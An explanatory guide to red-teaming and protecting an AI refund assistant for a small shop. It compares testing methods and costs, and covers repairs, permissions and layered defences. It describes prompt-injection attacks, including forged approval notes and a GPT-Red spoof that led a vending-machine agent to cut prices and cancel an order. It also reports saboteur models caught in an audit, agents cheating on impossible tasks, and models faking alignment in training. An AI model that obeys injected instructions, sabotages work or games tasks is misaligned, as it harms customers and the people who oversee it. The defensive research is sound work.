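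Before an update, the shop can run old customer e-mails through the new version, much as OpenAI did with old ChatGPT conversations. This doesn't require a list of failures, but it becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on. If the new version asks for a photograph where the old one refused, the customer's next saved message still responds to the refusal. Old e-mails also contain few requests for things the old model could not do, and those are the requests where a new ability is most likely to cause trouble, so the shop has to write new e-mails for each new ability.

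**Tests built from incidents.** Once staff know which features caused a failure, they write variations of it and withhold some from anyone who trains or repairs the system. For the false tip, good variations would go beyond police websites to include a petition, a product complaint and a form for reporting a neighbour, along with a harmless search box that the agent should still use. OpenAI found that improvement on tests built from its incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, but it published no figures.

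### When to repeat the search

The owner should write down the triggers in advance and make an employee responsible for each one. Otherwise every change looks too small to justify another search. The numbers here are invented and would suit a small shop.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, tool, kind of input, memory or permission | The hazard table and an unscripted test, before any customer uses it |
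| Success on a task the assistant could not do rises from under 5 percent to over 20 percent | The list of harms that this ability makes possible |
| The assistant may work twice as long or try twice as often | Searches that use many steps, with the monitor switched on |
| A group of conversations triples in a month or exceeds 2 percent of all e-mails | A reading of 50 conversations from the group, then new tests |
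| An incident or near miss, at the shop or at another company using the same model | Tests built from the incident within a week, and a search of old logs for earlier cases |
| Staff remove or relax a guardrail | Every test that relied on it |
| A model of similar ability becomes available without safeguards | The assessment of any harm that other companies' safeguards had been holding back |
| Three months without any of these | A fresh random sample of e-mails and one afternoon of unscripted testing |

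## Choosing a mix of methods and turning findings into protections

A small shop can't pay for every kind of search each time one of these triggers occurs, so the owner has to choose which ones to pay for. The table compares five methods. The ratings are rough judgements, and an unusually good tester or a badly written rubric could change most of them.

| Method | What people must name in advance | Cost per finding | Novelty | Reach to severe but rare harms | False alarms | Repeatability |
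|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | Trigger, behaviour and harm | Low, but most tests confirm what staff expect | Low | Good if somebody has imagined the harm | Few | High |
| Human red teaming | A broad aim | High | High | Depends on what the testers know | Few after review | Low |
| Search for a named failure | The behaviour and a way to recognise it | Low | New triggers | Good for the named harm only | Depends on the judge | Fairly high |
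| Search without a named failure | Seeds, prompts or a rubric | Low to find, higher to check | New triggers and behaviours | Weak if the rubric omits the harm | Many | Medium |
| Monitoring in use | Little for grouping conversations, more for alarms | Low for staff, but customers may already have suffered | High, including new harms | Poor, because the harm comes first | Many | Low, though staff can replay saved conversations |

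Figures for the cost of a finding are scarce. For *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) paid about $20,000 for 144 hours of work by seven expert red-teamers. The experts tried to make AI agents in a simulated bank obey instructions hidden in the data they read, an attack known as *prompt injection*. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, so each working attack cost about $52. Finding a new failure mode would cost more, because many of the 386 probably exploit the same weakness.

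Programs cost less per hour than human experts. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an agent that looked for security flaws in a network cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $139 for the experts in the bank study. The agent outperformed nine of the ten professionals it competed with, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025). But it raised more false alarms than they did, so part of the saving has to be spent on checking its findings.

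A program doesn't always repeat its success, either. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks by AI models on one unchanging target. Even the most reliable model broke in completely in only 85 percent of its runs. A team that searches once and finds nothing should run the search again.

Even a broad aim influences what testers try. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human testers. They adapted each set to three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, then gave all 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which produced 22,500 attacks on five models. The broadest and the most specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples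 of harm also increased the number of successful attacks, while defining harm reduced it. People may respond differently to the instructions, since the attacker was a model. Still, the owner could sensibly ask some testers to make the assistant do anything the shop would regret, and others to obtain one particular forbidden refund.

### People and programs on the same targets

Several studies have compared people and programs at attacking the same systems, and their results conflict. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 puzzles on Crucible, a public practice site. In a typical puzzle, the user has to extract a secret string of characters from a chatbot. Users who wrote programs to help them solved 69.5 percent of the puzzles they tried, while those who worked only by hand solved 47.6 percent.

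Persistence explains part of this gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, and a visitor who sent three messages and left counts as a manual failure. People who write programs may also be more skilled. But users had most reason to automate the hardest puzzles, which would make automation look less effective than it is. The researchers also had to infer who had used a program, mainly from the number, timing and content of the messages.

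Users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1 percent of their puzzles, while those who used only automated sessions solved 76.9 percent. This is weak evidence against combining the two, because many users in the first group may have turned to automation only after failing by hand.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the opposite. On a selected set of tests, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the human attackers succeeded every time. The human figure pools everyone's attempts, so it counts a success if any one person succeeded.

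By July 2026, a program had taken a large lead over human attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist it. On OpenAI's replica of an earlier public contest, GPT‑Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human contestants. Some of this lead came from testing draft attacks on the target. The accompanying paper, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT‑5.5, without this special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try its attacks out first.

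The most effective method can also change from one target to the next. In the simulated bank, the experts' attacks alone worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97.6 percent of the tasks, and adding the attacks from two automated methods did not raise that figure. Against GPT‑5.4 mini, the experts' attacks worked on 47.6 percent of the tasks and the automated attacks raised the total to 83.3 percent, so a developer who had used only experts would have badly underestimated that model's weakness.

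In all of these contests, the organisers had fixed the goal in advance, so the results measure how well each side finds triggers for a named failure. They are poor evidence about who would notice a failure nobody had named, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT‑Red would not consider. A success rate also doesn't measure variety. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a method can succeed often and still find fewer than a third as many distinct vulnerabilities as another.

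The Anthropic exercise with three saboteurs and two benign models came closer to an open search. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that the auditor agent held about 2,100 conversations, starting from about 700 seed instructions. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The researcher working with it caught the other two within two hours by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher knew to look for sabotage, so this test was still easier than looking for an unknown fault.

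Programs do best when the answer lies among thousands of small variations. In one Crucible puzzle, a chatbot guarded a database table, and a program got the contents on its 614th attempt by misspelling the table's name. Few people would have kept going that long. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark of 70 similar challenges, where AI models working alone solved up to 61 percent.

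People do best when a problem needs a fresh approach or a follow-up. Another Crucible user asked for the full answer to a riddle about the secret instead of asking for the secret itself, and got it after 12 attempts. In the network test, the best professionals tended to investigate further after finding a weakness. The agent reported some minor faults in one device and moved on, missing a flaw that would have let it run its own commands on that device.

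People can propose ideas, a program can try variations on them, and people can then read the strangest results. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) tested part of this process with 11 people, who used a tool that suggested attacks in the voices of different characters. Reworking the suggested attacks seemed more productive than inventing more characters, but the group was too small to confirm this.

### A budget for the refund assistant

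Suppose the shop has £4,000 for finding failures, including the staff time to check them, and spends it in blocks of £500. All the figures in the table are assumptions. Each further block spent on a method finds half as many new failure modes as the block before, and no two methods find the same mode. The value of a block is the loss the shop avoids in a year by repairing the failures found with it.

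| Method | New modes from the first £500 | Average loss per mode | Value of the first, second and third blocks | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | 4 | £400 | £1,600, £800, £400 | £1,000 |
| Human red teaming | 3 | £800 | £2,400, £1,200, £600 | £1,000 |
| Search for a named failure | 7 | £200 | £1,400, £700, £350 | £500 |
| Search without a named failure | 2 | £500 | £1,000, £500, £250 | £500 |
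| Monitoring in use | 2 | £900 | £1,800, £900, £450 | £1,000 |

The owner repeatedly buys the most valuable block available until the money runs out. The eight chosen blocks are worth £11,100 in total. The search for a named failure finds more failure modes with its first £500 than any other method, but the owner buys only one block of it because those failures would cost little.

Doubling the number of modes this search finds, from 7 to 14, would move only £500 to it from written scenarios. How quickly a method runs out of new findings matters more. If each block of human testing found only a quarter fewer modes than the one before, human testing would get £2,000 and every other method £500. That could easily happen if the shop recruits different people each time, but is less likely if the same five testers come back.

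The risk of a rare disaster can change the split just as much. Suppose the first £500 of monitoring also has a 5 percent chance of exposing the overheating charger before it causes £200,000 of damage. This adds £10,000 to the value of that block. If each later block is still worth half the one before, monitoring gets £2,000 and the search without a named failure gets nothing. Half the budget then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. The owner would do better to set money aside for severe harms first and use the calculation to divide the rest.

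The other assumptions are easier to check. The owner can spend £500 on each method, count the confirmed new failure modes, and use those counts to divide the remaining £1,500.

### Fixing the instance or the failure mode

A finding protects people only once someone changes the system, and that change may be too narrow. If staff discover that a forged note from the manager produces refunds, they could block e-mails that contain the note's wording, but the next fraudster could write a different note. Staff could instead make the payment program check the shop's own approval records, which customers can't edit, and ignore any claim of approval in a message. This works however the note is worded, and also when a customer claims that the manager agreed by telephone.

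GPT‑Red exploited a similar weakness in an AI agent that ran a vending machine at OpenAI's office and dealt with customers through Slack. GPT‑Red added false details to a message to make it seem to come from a trusted administrator. The agent then cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered an item worth more than $100 to sell also for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Blocking those particular false details would fix only this instance of the failure. To prevent other failures of the same kind, the developer would have the software take the sender's identity from the login and never from the message text.

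Staff can fix a failure mode only if they know the conditions that produce it. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) criticises automated tools for saving successful attacks without recording why they worked, which leaves developers to rely on general screening. It proposes saving explanations that further tests could refute. For the forged note, the explanation might be that the assistant pays whenever a message contains a written approval, whoever seems to have signed it. If so, a note signed by the courier should work too. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, and a repair based on it may miss the real cause.

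Staff then test the repair on variants they withheld while making it, and the result depends heavily on how different those variants are. OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6. The trained model failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT‑Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues set harder tests for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. They trained the model on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld some groups of tasks and one whole field, agentic coding. The model resisted more than 50 percent of these attacks, and 89 percent at best. The two results concern different kinds of attack, so the harder variants may explain only part of the gap.

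The shop's withheld variants should therefore include some that look very different from the original, such as an approval in Welsh or a photograph of a signed letter.

A fix can also make a system worse at its ordinary tasks. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. In the simulated bank, it cut the success rate of combined human and automated attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 97.6 to 9.5 percent, but on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only from 100 to 97.8 percent. Success on customer-service tasks fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. On programming tasks, however, Haiku 4.5's success rate fell from 66 to 57 percent, because one misread character can spoil a change to a program.

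To check for such damage, staff should rerun their tests with honest customers after each repair. If the shop gets 400 honest refund requests a month and the repair wrongly rejects 3 percent of them, the shop turns away 12 customers, perhaps to stop two forged notes. OpenAI ran a similar check on GPT‑5.6 and reports that the training did not make it refuse legitimate requests. Comparing the old and new versions' replies to ordinary e-mails, as Pope and colleagues did with edited models, can also reveal side effects nobody thought to test for.

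Later updates can undo a repair. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three models to follow harmless instructions in pictures. None of the training examples contained an attack, yet hidden instructions in pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often after the training. A developer who only wanted to improve how a model reads screenshots could weaken its defence against hidden instructions without noticing, so staff should keep the withheld variants and rerun them after every update.

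### Protections that need no scenario

Some protections limit the damage from a failure, whatever its cause. The owner has to know which losses matter but doesn't have to predict how they would happen.

Narrow permissions are the simplest example. The refund assistant only needs to send money to the card used for the order. If the payment program enforces that limit, no e-mail can make the assistant pay a stranger. Similarly, the assistant can't disclose other customers' addresses if it has no access to them. The vending machine's agent could cancel one customer's order at another person's request because nothing outside the model prevented it.

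A spending limit puts a ceiling on the losses from tricks that nobody has discovered yet:

greatest loss = daily limit × days until somebody notices

With a limit of £400 a day and ten days to detection, a new trick can cost the shop at most £4,000. If better monitoring shortens the delay to two days, the maximum loss falls to £800. But the limit has to suit the loss it is meant to prevent. GPT‑Red never got a price below the vending machine's $0.50 minimum, but that minimum gave little protection for an item worth more than $100. A minimum based on each item's cost would have protected the owner much better.

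Making actions reversible gives people time to catch a mistake. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours and keep deleted records in an archive for 30 days. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their refunds. Disclosures can't be made reversible, because nobody can take back an address once a stranger has read it.

The assistant also needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face mostly began looking for ways to cheat when their tasks were impossible. The shop can add an outcome called "cannot complete, passed to staff", count it as correct when the task is impossible, and make sure an employee reads the message.

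The bank study offers some evidence for stopping to ask. With its default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out none of the hidden instructions in the reported trials, and it often postponed financial actions when the details were unclear. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and should not ask questions. Fixed attacks then succeeded on 1.5 percent of the tasks, and the experts later reached 97.6 percent on the banking tasks. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the rise from 0 to 1.5 percent is small and there is no expert result under the default instructions for comparison. Asking also makes the assistant less useful, since one that refers every e-mail to staff saves them no work.

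None of these limits would help with the overheating charger, because the assistant stays within its permissions. The shop still depends on grouping its conversations to find failures of that kind.

### Whether layers of protection add up

Developers hope that several imperfect protections will together make a reliable one. If three protections each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1 percent. But if a common cause defeats all three in 5 percent of cases, and each still fails 10 percent of the time overall, they fail together in slightly more than 5 percent of cases, about 50 times as often as if their failures were independent.

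Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 5 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time but is unaffected by the common cause would reduce it to about 1.5 percent. The second layer is the better choice, even though it is less reliable, because it fails for different reasons.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) looked for common causes of failure among seven techniques for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. They compared the techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: rewarding answers that people prefer, rewarding answers that another AI prefers, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model pretending to share its developers'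 aims during training and answers being nearly as hard to judge as to produce. Six of the seven techniques can also fail if a model applies what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way.

These judgements rest on reasoning about the techniques, not on measured failure rates, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Some entries in their table are debatable. For example, it lists a technique called iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion between AIs, but their text says it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and testing, which might fail for other reasons. The paper is therefore a good reason to check for shared weaknesses, but it can't supply a figure like the 5 percent in the example.

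For the shop, the most likely common cause is a shared language model. If the assistant, the filter on incoming e-mails and the monitor all run on the same model, a message that misleads one may well mislead the others. Using another company's model for the filter helps only partly. *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a month-long contest with more than 2 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules. Depending on the model, 15 to 50 percent of attacks transferred from one model to another. A spending limit in the payment program is a more independent layer because it doesn't read the e-mail.

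Testing each layer separately can't reveal a common cause of failure. OpenAI's tests of its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident have this limitation, since they produced separate results for different safeguards. The shop can check for a common cause by collecting 40 e-mails that got past the filter and running them through the monitor. If each layer fails 10 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the monitor should miss about 4 of them. With the common cause in the example, it would miss about 21.
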